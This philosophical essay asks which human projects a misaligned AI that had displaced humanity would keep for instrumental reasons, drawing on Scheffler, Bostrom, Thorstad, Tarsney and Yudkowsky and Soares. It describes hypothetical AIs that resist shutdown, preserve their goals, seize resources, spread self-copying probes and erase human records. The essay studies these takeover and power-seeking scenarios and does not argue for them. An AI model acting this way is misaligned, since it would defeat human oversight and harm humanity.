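# Which human projects a misaligned AI would have instrumental reason to continue

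## The collective afterlife and the argument from usefulness

A misaligned AI is one whose final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, differ from those its makers or humanity at large would want it to have. People who write about such systems usually imagine one powerful enough to act on its goals unhindered, and ask whether humanity would survive it. A narrower question is which human projects it would continue. "Project" is used loosely here for a shared undertaking with its own aims and standards that many people carry on over generations, such as physics, music, moral philosophy, the world's religions or the writing of history. An AI that cared about none of these might still find some of them useful. The usual guess, which can be called selective inheritance, is that it would keep physics, engineering and mathematics, since any agent that wants to rearrange the world needs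 them, and would let art, religion, moral philosophy and history lapse.

Whether a misaligned AI would continue human projects matters only if people have a stake in what happens to their projects after they die. In two lectures at Berkeley that were not about machines, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that they do, and that the stake is larger than they realise.

### Two ways for humanity to end

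In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "collective afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death, though he admits the name is a bit of a tease. He takes it for granted that others will live on after him, but he does not believe in a "personal afterlife", his term for the traditional idea that people survive their own deaths.

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you will live out a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler guesses that few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. Few would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide to decide whether the collision was welcome on balance. Most would feel dismay, and many of their activities would seem less worthwhile. A scientist searching for a cure for cancer might lose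 heart at the prospect of everyone else's death, even though she now works happily knowing that the cure will probably come after her own.

The asteroid case is hard to interpret because the asteroid also kills everybody you love, early and violently, which would be horrifying by itself. So Scheffler takes a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which human beings have become infertile and no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still have a full life, but no one will come after them. James imagines a world so apathetic that even sex loses its appeal and the government opens "national porn shops" to revive interest. Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and detach themselves from them emotionally. He has no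 data and freely acknowledges that any prediction about such a world is speculation, but he stipulates that the conjecture is true and works out what would follow.

Scheffler responds to two rival explanations of the gloom. The first is that people would despair only because they had grown up expecting humanity to go on. He finds it at least as plausible that a generation raised knowing it was the last would never have acquired the confidence in the first place. The second is that the fear is selfish, since the last people alive will have nobody to nurse them in old age. If that were right, well-programmed caregiver robots should restore everyone's calm, and he finds that incredible.

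Scheffler goes further and concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He points out that everyone now alive will soon be dead, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, whereas we would see it as a catastrophe if no one were born after us. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, replies that the infertile world contains both losses, the death of the present generation and the absence of any later one, so it cannot show which is worse. That seems right. Scheffler has another case that separates the two losses, a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human being on earth. He would choose the first without hesitating. But the second option also brings the immediate death of everyone he loves and years of solitude, so the choice is a poor test of which loss is worse. Hiller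 would leave the question to social scientists.

The conjecture does not depend on that ranking, but it has critics too. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, accepts that the particular things people value might change in the infertile world, but argues that a robust notion of value could survive there. Scheffler concedes part of this. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, friendship probably would too, and the wish to put a hotel on a Monopoly square would be no more pointless than before. Mark Johnston objects more sweepingly that if Scheffler is right, life is a Ponzi scheme, because each generation depends on the next for the worth of what it does, and eventually there will be a last one. John Danaher discusses this objection for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Scheffler's lectures offer a partial answer,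 which is that people do not seem to need humanity to be immortal, only to last for a long and indefinite time after they die. But he is not sure that they have a reason for this attitude, and suspects that they simply cannot think about billions of years. His answer therefore describes people's psychology without resolving Johnston's objection.

The question about AI requires only a weak version of the conjecture, namely that part of what makes a project worth joining, for many people, is that it will go on without them. Scheffler distinguishes three claims. The attitudinal thesis is that things would matter less to us if we lost confidence in the collective afterlife. The evaluative thesis is that they are valuable only if there really is one, and the justificatory thesis is that we are justified in caring about them only if there is one. The conjecture directly supports only the first.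 To show that people tacitly accept the others, he imagines a drug that would make the inhabitants of the infertile world believe, falsely, in future generations. Their work would feel worthwhile again, but he thinks most of them would not consider the drug as good a remedy as restored fertility, because they had wanted there to be future people and the drug supplies only the belief. A comforting but false assurance that an AI will carry on one's life's work would fail for the same reason.

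Scheffler declines to predict what would happen to several of the projects in the usual guess. Artists, composers and novelists have no practical target like a cure, but they work with an audience in mind, and under the doomsday scenario the audience would not be around for long. He asks whether they would carry on, and whether historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists would, and answers, "Perhaps, but the answer is not obvious." Later he imagines a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and cannot decide whether the man has made a mistake or has discovered something about what the research was worth all along. Scheffler treats the physicist and the historian alike, since both do scholarly work with no obvious practical aim and he is asking how such work depends on the future. They differ only when one asks how a future agent would use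 their work.

### Intelligence without human interests

No agent remains in Scheffler's two scenarios. If a misaligned AI displaces humanity, the AI remains, and it may well be doing physics. What else it does depends on its final goals and its instrumental reasons. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when it helps achieve a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone feels a drive to do it, but it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person wants.

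Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. For example, an AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in its future. There are some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

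Bostrom argues that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still want to count sand, though many people expect that such a mind would notice it was wasting its talents. One defense of his thesis is David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, the AI could believe that counting sand is worthless and go on counting. Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume, however. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this man irrational,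 but he could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

These replies seem sufficient to defend the thesis as Bostrom states it. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a sand-counting AI is or how hard it would be to build something better.

Bostrom closes the paper with a list of values that people associate with wisdom and that a superintelligence need not share: scientific curiosity, benevolence, spiritual enlightenment and contemplation, indifference to material gain, a taste for refined culture or for simple pleasures, humility and selflessness. He says that someone might deliberately build a superintelligence that valued such things, but that one that cares only about the decimals of pi is equally possible and probably easier to build. The inclusion of scientific curiosity tends to surprise people who think of an advanced AI as a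 kind of scientist, but Bostrom gives science no special status as a final goal. If a system without scientific curiosity continued physics, it would do so as a means to its other goals.

### Five premises

The argument from usefulness combines Scheffler's idea of a collective afterlife, Bostrom's account of instrumental goals, and the usual guess about whether a misaligned AI would continue physics and art. Neither philosopher makes the argument himself.

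1. The AI's final goals include no human project.
2. The AI continues an activity only if doing so serves its goals better than other uses of the same resources.
3. Physics, engineering and mathematics pass this test.
4. Art, religion, moral philosophy and history fail it.
5. A project has an afterlife in the AI only if the AI continues it.

Therefore, of these projects, only the sciences (counting mathematics and engineering among them) could have an afterlife in the AI.

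The reasoning is valid, but it supports no conclusion about cookery, law or football, which appear in neither premise 3 nor premise 4. The exclusions depend on premises 2, 4 and 5. Premise 1 explains why only usefulness counts, since an AI that loved music for its own sake would serve its goals simply by composing.

Premise 1 is also stronger than the claim that an AI is misaligned. An AI could have goals that its makers would hate and still care about some human project for its own sake, perhaps in a warped form. An AI that calculates pi forever, for example, is doing a kind of mathematics. Bostrom shows only that an AI without any such goals is possible. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that we should expect one. "You don't get what you train for," Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, comparing AI training to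 human evolution. A liking for fatty foods led our ancestors to eat well, but after people invented Oreos and Doritos, the small gap between what they pursued and what kept them healthy became a large one. Soares expects a similar gap to open between an AI's helpfulness today and its behaviour once it has better technology.

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay by JDP on the forum LessWrong, argues against that expectation. JDP says that large models that learn from data about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, and that systems that start from human culture may turn out recognisably like us: curious, liable to boredom and inclined to have fun together. By multiplying six rough guesses about such traits, he estimates a chance of about 46 per cent that people would recognise our successors as valuable, then lowers it to one in three to allow for whatever the list left out. One reader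 objected that the multiplication treats the six traits as independent. The number deserves little weight in any case. More importantly, JDP concedes that models can agree in how they describe the universe and still have different goals, so the paperclip maximiser remains possible. Premise 1 is therefore best taken as a supposition about one kind of AI, and whether anyone will build that kind is a separate dispute.

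Premise 2 follows from Bostrom's picture of an agent that is good at means-ends reasoning, at least once it has no rivals to placate. The premise is demanding because it compares a project with other uses of the same resources. An AI might gain a little from keeping an opera house open and still dismantle it because the steel would serve its goals better elsewhere. The same test applies to research. Bostrom points out that knowledge takes time, effort and storage, and that an agent may prefer to have less of it.

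The closest thing to a single source for the third and fourth premises is Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), in which he asks which human pursuits would emerge from any goal at all. He thinks physics would, since even a paperclip maximiser will want to study it to build better machines for making paperclips. This fits Bostrom's companion thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same means. Art and music might not emerge, because if they come mostly from a drive to signal one's qualities to others, an AI with a different relation to individuality may lack that drive. Music in particular looks to Alexander like a spandrel, a by-product of other features of the human brain. In the bleaker of his two stories about the future, the AI does not care about philosophy and erases the records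 of human history to turn their atoms into paperclips.

Premise 4 claims more than these sources support. Alexander says only that art "might" drop out of an AI that somebody had ruthlessly optimised for one goal. He writes of philosophy in general and of history as a stock of records rather than as an inquiry, and he leaves out religion. Bostrom includes spiritual contemplation only among the things that a superintelligence need not value for their own sake, and he lists scientific curiosity there too. If absence from an AI's final goals showed that an activity was useless to it, physics would be useless to it as well as prayer. Premise 4 therefore needs a separate demonstration, for each project, that the activity contains nothing such an AI could use.

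JDP, by contrast, thinks most human behaviour is instrumentally convergent, and that we should assume any given behaviour is until we have good reason to think otherwise. A reader of his essay sensibly replied that much of what people do may be a by-product of something useful, and that an AI that performed the useful function by another mechanism would have different by-products. That answer applies directly to music if Alexander is right about it. It is less clearly right for history, which looks more like an attempt to find things out.

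The fifth premise cannot be attributed to any author. Scheffler comes close when he remarks that to value something is, almost by definition, to want it sustained, but he is thinking of human successors who keep a tradition going. Extending the idea to an AI is contestable, since an AI might store a project's products or apply its results without continuing the project.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the sciences *could* have an afterlife in the AI, because continuation may be necessary for an afterlife without being enough. In a footnote, Scheffler considers a related case, asking whether our confidence in what we do would be restored if human beings were about to vanish but a new species of nonhuman persons was about to appear. If we cared only that somebody should share our values and keep up our ways of life, such persons might serve as well as human ones. He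 thinks they could offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but that most of us would not find them as good as human successors. A paperclip maximiser that studies physics for the sake of its machines has much less to offer, since it shares none of our values and may not be a person at all.

Views differ on whether a single surviving project would be worth anything alone. In JDP's estimates, a future with some of the right ingredients keeps some of the value. Yudkowsky's view, as one of JDP's readers summarises it, is that losing any one essential ingredient removes nearly all of the value. On that view, a universe full of excellent physics research and nothing else would be about as bad as one without the physics.

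The most pointed doubt came in response to a proposal to prepare successors on purpose. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that if humanity were on the brink of extinction, it might be useful to envision a successor able to preserve humanity's value and hand it down. A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with counterparts in science, morality and culture. They take their fields to ever greater heights, but no conscious being notices, and the reply questions whether that world has much value. It compares the scenario to an offer of extra years of life spent sleepwalking, acquiring encyclopaedic knowledge without ever being aware of it. Probably few people would accept such an offer. The example casts doubt on the value of unconscious science as much as unconscious art, and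 it applies to the kind of system in the usual risk scenarios, a powerful AI with no inner life. Whether a real one would have an inner life is unknown. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten essay, treats this as a matter of luck. Perhaps anything smart enough to displace us would be at least as conscious as we are, or perhaps only a few of the many useful ways of processing information involve consciousness.

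## When an AI has reason to seek knowledge, and when it stops

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it makes an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. He thinks this thesis, instrumental convergence, lets us predict some of what a very capable AI would do even if we know almost nothing about what it wants.

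Nick Bostrom proposes five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Human inquiry is relevant to the goals of intelligence and technology. An agent that knows more tends to make better decisions, so agents with very different final goals will value many kinds of information. They won't value every kind, and the exceptions affect which human sciences a misaligned AI would continue and for how long.

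### What knowledge is worth to an agent that doesn't love it

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it. Suppose a landslide has blocked one of two roads, a driver has no idea which, and the wrong choice would delay her by an hour. If she guesses, she will lose half an hour on average. Finding out which road is blocked is therefore worth up to half an hour of her time. Knowing the name of the engineer who built the roads is worth nothing to her, because it would not change which road she takes.

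Bostrom notes that, under this definition, information never has negative value, and information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value for that agent. He adds that the standard model is idealised, since it leaves out agents that value knowledge for its own sake and assumes that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. A negotiator whose opponents could read her mind, for example, might be better off not knowing the highest price her side would pay.

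Knowledge also takes resources to acquire and maintain, so an agent may cut back when it needs less. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Similarly, an agent has reason to make its beliefs consistent only as far as this serves its goals. A clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities don't add up, but an agent that never bets has little reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs.

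Bostrom applies the same reasoning to technology. He calls an agent a "singleton" if it has no serious rivals and can decide the course of the world alone. A superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, but it might leave others undeveloped because it foresees no use for them or because the benefits wouldn't justify the resources needed. It might also avoid a technology that could threaten its own stability. And it would lack a common human motive for research, the fear that a rival will develop a technology first.

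### Critics of the thesis

An agent might decline to pursue something that would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, with Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

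Several researchers have tried to support the thesis with mathematics. Thorstad focuses on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down for good. It has further choices only if it enters a room. For any assignment of rewards to the possible states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour entering a room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents would tend to resist being switched off, and conjecture that they would also tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

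Thorstad replies that the theorem is about keeping options open, and that the step from there to taking over the world is only a conjecture. An agent acts on the rewards it actually has, so we learn little about what it will do by counting across shuffled versions of them. He also objects that the counting proves too much. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. That seems a serious problem for forecasting an AI's behaviour from the theorem alone.

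Thorstad's criticism does much less damage to the claim that an AI would seek useful knowledge. He is not surprised that artificial agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. He doubts that this must involve disempowering humanity, since an agent might want to benefit people or save the whales. The argument from usefulness, by contrast, starts with an AI that has no human project among its final goals and nobody to stop it. An earlier version of his criticism, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent strips the resources from any region of the universe it is indifferent to, provided it gains by doing so. Thorstad finds this plausible but not very novel, and compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning.

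One part of Thorstad's criticism does apply here. Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify how far an agent would pursue a convergent goal, and an AI might want to know some physics, but much less than physicists want to know.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom and offers a proof that covers information. In the proof, an agent must choose among several actions and can first learn something without giving anything up. It keeps the same actions afterwards and can ignore what it learned, so such information can add to its options but never removes any. If we picked the agent's final goals at random, it would be at least as likely to accept the information as to refuse it. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

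Tarsney admits that an agent can almost never get information without giving something up. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and often we can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That suits the present question, which concerns an AI that already has such power. But even this AI would have to decide whether each piece of research was worth what it had to give up.

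### A worked example

How much knowledge an AI would seek depends on what counts as furthering its goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the simplest account is that research promotes the goal if it raises the expected number of paperclips.

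Suppose, then, that such an AI has R units of resources, and that each unit it puts into production yields one paperclip. It can first spend c units on a research project that has a probability p of raising the yield by a fraction g. Without the research it makes R paperclips. With the research it has R − c units left, each of which yields 1 + pg paperclips on average, so it can expect (R − c)(1 + pg). The research pays if this is more than R, which simplifies to:

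p × g > c / (R − c)

Equivalently, (R − c) × p × g must exceed c. The left-hand side is the value of the information to the AI, meaning the extra output it can expect from learning whether a better method exists before it commits its remaining resources. The right-hand side is the amount of resources it uses to get that information. The table gives three cases, each with c equal to 10 units and a possible improvement of 50 per cent.

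| Resources (R) | Chance of success (p) | Expected extra output | Cost (c) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 24.75 | 10 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | about 2.5 | 10 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | about 2,500 | 10 | Yes |

Both of the lower rows describe the same project, with a 0.5 per cent chance of success. It becomes worthwhile for the richer AI because a discovery improves everything the AI produces, while the research still takes only 10 units. The poorer AI needs odds of about one in fifty to justify the research, but odds of roughly one in fifty thousand are enough for the richer one.

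These results depend on the assumptions that output is proportional to resources, that the AI cares only about the expected total and knows the odds, and that the research causes no delay. If the AI had to halt production while it waited for the answer, and lost half a per cent of its output as a result, the loss would grow with its wealth, and the long shot in the last row would no longer be worthwhile. A real agent could avoid most of that loss by researching and producing at the same time, so the no-delay assumption is not absurd.

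If the assumptions are roughly right, a very rich AI would fund research that looks hopeless to us. It could spend a thousandth of its million units on a hundred independent projects, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and have about a 39 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. An AI that controlled a planet's resources would be even richer relative to the resources needed to read a library. Such an AI could fund both physics and less useful fields, so anyone who claims it would ignore a field entirely has to show that the field's expected use to it is close to nil.

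The example counts against the view that a misaligned AI would simply ignore art, religion, moral philosophy and history. But once the AI has used ten units on an investigation and has its answer, it has no reason to repeat the investigation. It would need a further reason to continue a project that humans carry on over generations.

An AI's instrumental reasons to do research of any kind eventually run out. Suppose that each round of research uses 10 units of the AI's resources and has a 5 per cent chance of success, and that the improvement from a success halves every round, from 50 per cent to 25 to 12.5 and so on. An AI with 1,000 units would stop after two rounds, and an AI with a million units would stop after twelve. A thousand times the resources adds only ten rounds, because each doubling makes about one more round worthwhile. Nobody knows how quickly the gains from real discoveries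 shrink, and a field could produce little for a century and then something large. But as long as the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, having more resources only delays the point at which the AI stops.

Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it repeatedly checks their number and whether they meet the specification, and it never stops acquiring resources for more checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has nothing better to do, so even a minute gain is worth having. The paperclip maximiser in the worked example has another use for its resources, since it can't turn what it uses for research into paperclips. Whether an AI's inquiries ever end therefore depends partly on what else it wants. Even endless inquiry may offer little of what scientists value if the AI is only recounting the same 32 paperclips.

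### Exploring first and exploiting afterwards

An agent that doesn't yet know which options are best has to divide its time between looking for better ones and using the best one it has. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and illustrate it with a row of levers that pay different rewards. Suppose one lever reliably pays 5 coins a pull. An untried lever has a 20 per cent chance of paying 10 coins every time and otherwise never pays, and one pull will reveal which. With 100 pulls left, a player who sticks to the reliable lever gets 500 coins, and a player who tests the other one first can expect 596. With three pulls left, the same test lowers the expected total from 15 coins to 14, because the untried lever's odds are the same but the player has less time to benefit from a discovery.

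Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a superintelligence in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake, has a billion galaxies at its disposal, and cannot work out in advance which recipe is best. For the first million years it might use up one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same kind twice, until the expected gain from another recipe was infinitesimal. Then it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best kind and eat only that until the end of time.

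They use cheesecake only as an example of a goal, and argue that an AI with that goal would be making no mistake. It would know that humans would find the arrangement unbearably dull, but it wouldn't care. It wouldn't have neglected science either, because during the first phase it would also have explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping. A billionth of its resources would be enough for vastly more research than humanity has ever done.

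The abrupt switch to a single recipe depends on the assumption that a cheesecake's tastiness never changes. An agent in a changing environment has reason to keep exploring, because its old answers go out of date. An AI that meant to last for billions of years would have to cope with dying stars, and perhaps with other civilisations, so it might keep some capacity for research indefinitely. But it would use that capacity when something went wrong or a new opportunity appeared, whereas a human physicist usually wants to know the answer even without such a reason.

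### Doing the work of curiosity without the feeling

None of these calculations includes a desire for knowledge for its own sake. Many people suspect that this is a flaw, because the most valuable discoveries often come from people who had no idea what they would find. They think a mind that took no delight in learning would miss things a curious mind would find by chance, and that a superintelligence that noticed this would make itself curious.

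The If Anyone Builds It essay mainly replies to this line of thought. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a mind with no interest in learning anything would do badly, but they deny that a mind must therefore enjoy learning. Human curiosity has several parts: an impulse to investigate, pleasure in following that impulse, and the conviction that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. Only the investigating helps an agent get what it wants, and an agent could decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information.

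The obvious difficulty is that some discoveries are worth more than anyone could have estimated, as when someone digs up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people don't investigate at random, even when they think they have no reason. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes you very curious, a discoloured patch of soil makes you slightly curious, and waking up with your hand still attached to your wrist doesn't make you curious at all. Evolution tuned these reactions to the sorts of things that tended to be worth investigating. An AI could study the history of lucky discoveries, learn what kinds of information turn out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons, and adopt a policy, such as always investigating squawking and digging up odd patches of soil whenever digging takes little effort.

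On this account, an AI could have purely practical reasons to do basic research. It would not need to foresee how a particular experiment would be useful if similar experiments had proved useful often enough in the past.

An AI might also do some of this work better than we do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied to explain lightning by the anger of Thor, and that the correct explanation bores many students because it involves dense mathematics. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has not had time to adapt it to science. An AI that calculated the value of information could pursue tedious subjects as readily as exciting ones.

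Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without curiosity would not adopt it just because we told it how enjoyable curiosity is. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can predict that it would be glad afterward if it rebuilt itself to enjoy discovery, but also that it would then spend resources on enjoyment and make fewer cubes, so it declines. They compare the offer to a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors when you want to get into the car, and the drug would not make you any better at errands like buying groceries.

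This is a convincing reply to the claim that any superintelligence must be curious in the way people are. The prediction of what an AI would be like instead is less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide when to seek knowledge by pure calculation, because that is the most efficient way, but they say this isn't guaranteed. They are more confident that it will not care about specifically human curiosity.

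### When a means becomes an end

One critic of Yudkowsky has replied that boredom, at least, is a universal instrumental value rather than a human peculiarity. Anything that searches a large and mostly unexplored space efficiently has to avoid going over the same ground, and boredom produces more or less that behaviour. On this view, the optimiser that repeats itself for ever is an unfair example, because it has already searched everything worth searching. Human boredom also looks partly instrumental, since we tire of a solved puzzle much faster than we tire of food.

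The critic seems right that an efficient AI, like a restless human being, would keep moving on to new things while there is still a lot to find. Yudkowsky accepts that there is an efficient way to balance exploration against exploitation, but holds that it leads to a future we would regard as worthless. Once there was nothing useful left to discover, an AI with purely instrumental boredom would stop searching, while a person who values novelty for its own sake would continue. The critic's reply therefore gives us reason to expect a long and varied period of research, but not to expect the research to continue after it stops being useful.

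That would change if the AI came to value discovery for its own sake, which its makers might arrange on purpose. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long advocated building curiosity into learning systems by rewarding them for improvements in their own ability to predict or compress what they observe. Such a system gets no reward from a pattern it has already mastered, or from random noise, which it can never learn to predict. It has to look for things that it doesn't understand yet but could. Schmidhuber's proposal shows that one can build a drive resembling scientific curiosity and that the drive has practical advantages for a learner, but not that an AI without the drive would acquire it.

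Training might also produce such a drive by accident. This probably happened in human evolution, since finding things out helped our ancestors survive and people now do it for pleasure. Researchers who simulate the evolution of reward functions, the signals that measure how well a learning system is doing, get similar results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who explain that evolution often favours rewards for means as well as ends, because a learner that gets some reward along the way learns faster. Biologists use the same idea to explain why a desire to play seems hardwired in animals although play contributes only indirectly to reproduction.

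Artificial agents can make the same substitution. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue the keys as well as the open chests, and in an environment with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that this tells us much about advanced systems, because a model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys would be silly. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so when he asked. Its answer shows that it understands the task, but is weaker evidence about what it would pursue when acting on its own, since people who can explain why money is only a means sometimes hoard it too.

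The main result of Marklund and colleagues concerns a different substitution, in which an AI mistakes a human's means for her ends. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An AI that learns her goals from her choices can easily conclude that she wants vegetables for their own sake when she eats them only for her health. Marklund and colleagues study a simple environment in which an agent must go through an unpleasant intermediate step to reach a large reward, then wait a long time before trying again. They prove that if the reward is large enough and the wait long enough, assigning even a little of the goal's value to the intermediate step makes the agent stay there forever. Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a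 ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level.

They do not show that an AI's own research methods would turn into final goals, but the ladder suggests what might go wrong if that happened. Suppose that training left an AI with a liking for the moment when it solves a puzzle. Easy puzzles provide that moment far more often than difficult physics does, so the AI might give up physics and solve easy puzzles indefinitely. A taste for learning, of the kind Schmidhuber wants to build in, would be harder to satisfy this way, because a puzzle that teaches nothing new would give no reward.

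Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, "just like humans did", and that an AI whose training rewarded random exploration might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They think those instincts would very likely not be exactly like human curiosity. They also suggest that an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

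That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with their story about the titanium cubes. The cube maximiser refuses to become a lover of discovery because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that already had discovery among its final goals should refuse to become a mere calculator, because there would then be less discovery. It would willingly replace its curiosity only if curiosity were just a habit that served its other goals. Bostrom's thesis supports this, since he lists keeping one's final goals among the convergent goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by contrast, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI could let its love of discovery lapse without reasoning badly about means and ends, and we can't infer from its intelligence alone that it would go on loving discovery.

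An AI that did keep a love of inquiry would have a reason to continue research after the research had stopped being useful for its other goals, at least if what it loved was recognisably science. The first premise of the argument from usefulness would then no longer apply to that AI.

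## Physics, engineering and mathematics as means

An AI that didn't value discovery for its own sake would still do research whenever it expected the results to be worth more than the resources required. Premise 3 of the argument from usefulness is that research in physics, engineering and mathematics meets this condition. But each field includes many kinds of work, and the premise could be true of some and false of others. Engineers design both power stations and dentists' chairs, and physicists study both semiconductors and the first second after the Big Bang.

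### Engineering

A misaligned AI would have a stronger instrumental reason to continue engineering than physics or mathematics. Bostrom writes that better technology, at its simplest, is a more efficient way of turning inputs into outputs that an agent values, and almost any agent with goals in the physical world can use that. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital's online AI alignment reference work, asks the reader to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You couldn't tell what the builders wanted, but you would be sure that somebody had built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with almost any aim. Diamonds and paperclips are made of different materials, but the best way to power a diamond factory is probably also the best way to power a paperclip factory.

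Bostrom's examples of technologies that a singleton would probably want are molecular nanotechnology, or some even more capable way of manufacturing things, and the von Neumann probe, a spaceship that repairs and copies itself. Only one probe has to succeed, because it can build more from whatever it finds where it lands. By designing and launching a single probe, the AI could gradually collect a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how best to run it.

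These examples are very general capabilities. Arbital warns that a narrower strategy is less likely to be best for most agents. Nearly all of them may want resources, but few will want to mine them with pickaxes. Much of human engineering is narrow in this way, because it serves human bodies and habits. An AI that had displaced humanity would have no use for hearing aids, kitchens or airport terminals, and it could drop most of what aircraft designers know about keeping passengers comfortable. Bostrom makes the related point that a technology is better or worse only relative to somebody's goals. Mechanical looms produced cloth more efficiently, but they also made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them.

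Bostrom gives several reasons, besides uselessness, the resources required and the risk to its own stability, why a singleton might not develop a technology. It might discount the future so heavily that it rejects any research whose benefits are distant. It might have a final goal that rules out a line of research, as in Arbital's example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors. It might have made a binding commitment that still holds after becoming inconvenient. And it might avoid technologies that would make its own collapse more dangerous, such as easy ways to produce weapons of mass destruction.

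Each of these reasons would remove some technologies but leave engineering as a whole in place. The end of arms races could remove more. People build fighter aircraft, missile defences, banknotes that are hard to forge and much security software only because other people are working against them. An AI with no rivals on earth would need such things only if it expected threats from elsewhere, such as another civilisation's AI. Bostrom thinks this possibility complicates an AI's reasons in ways nobody fully understands yet, so the AI might keep some weapons research as insurance.

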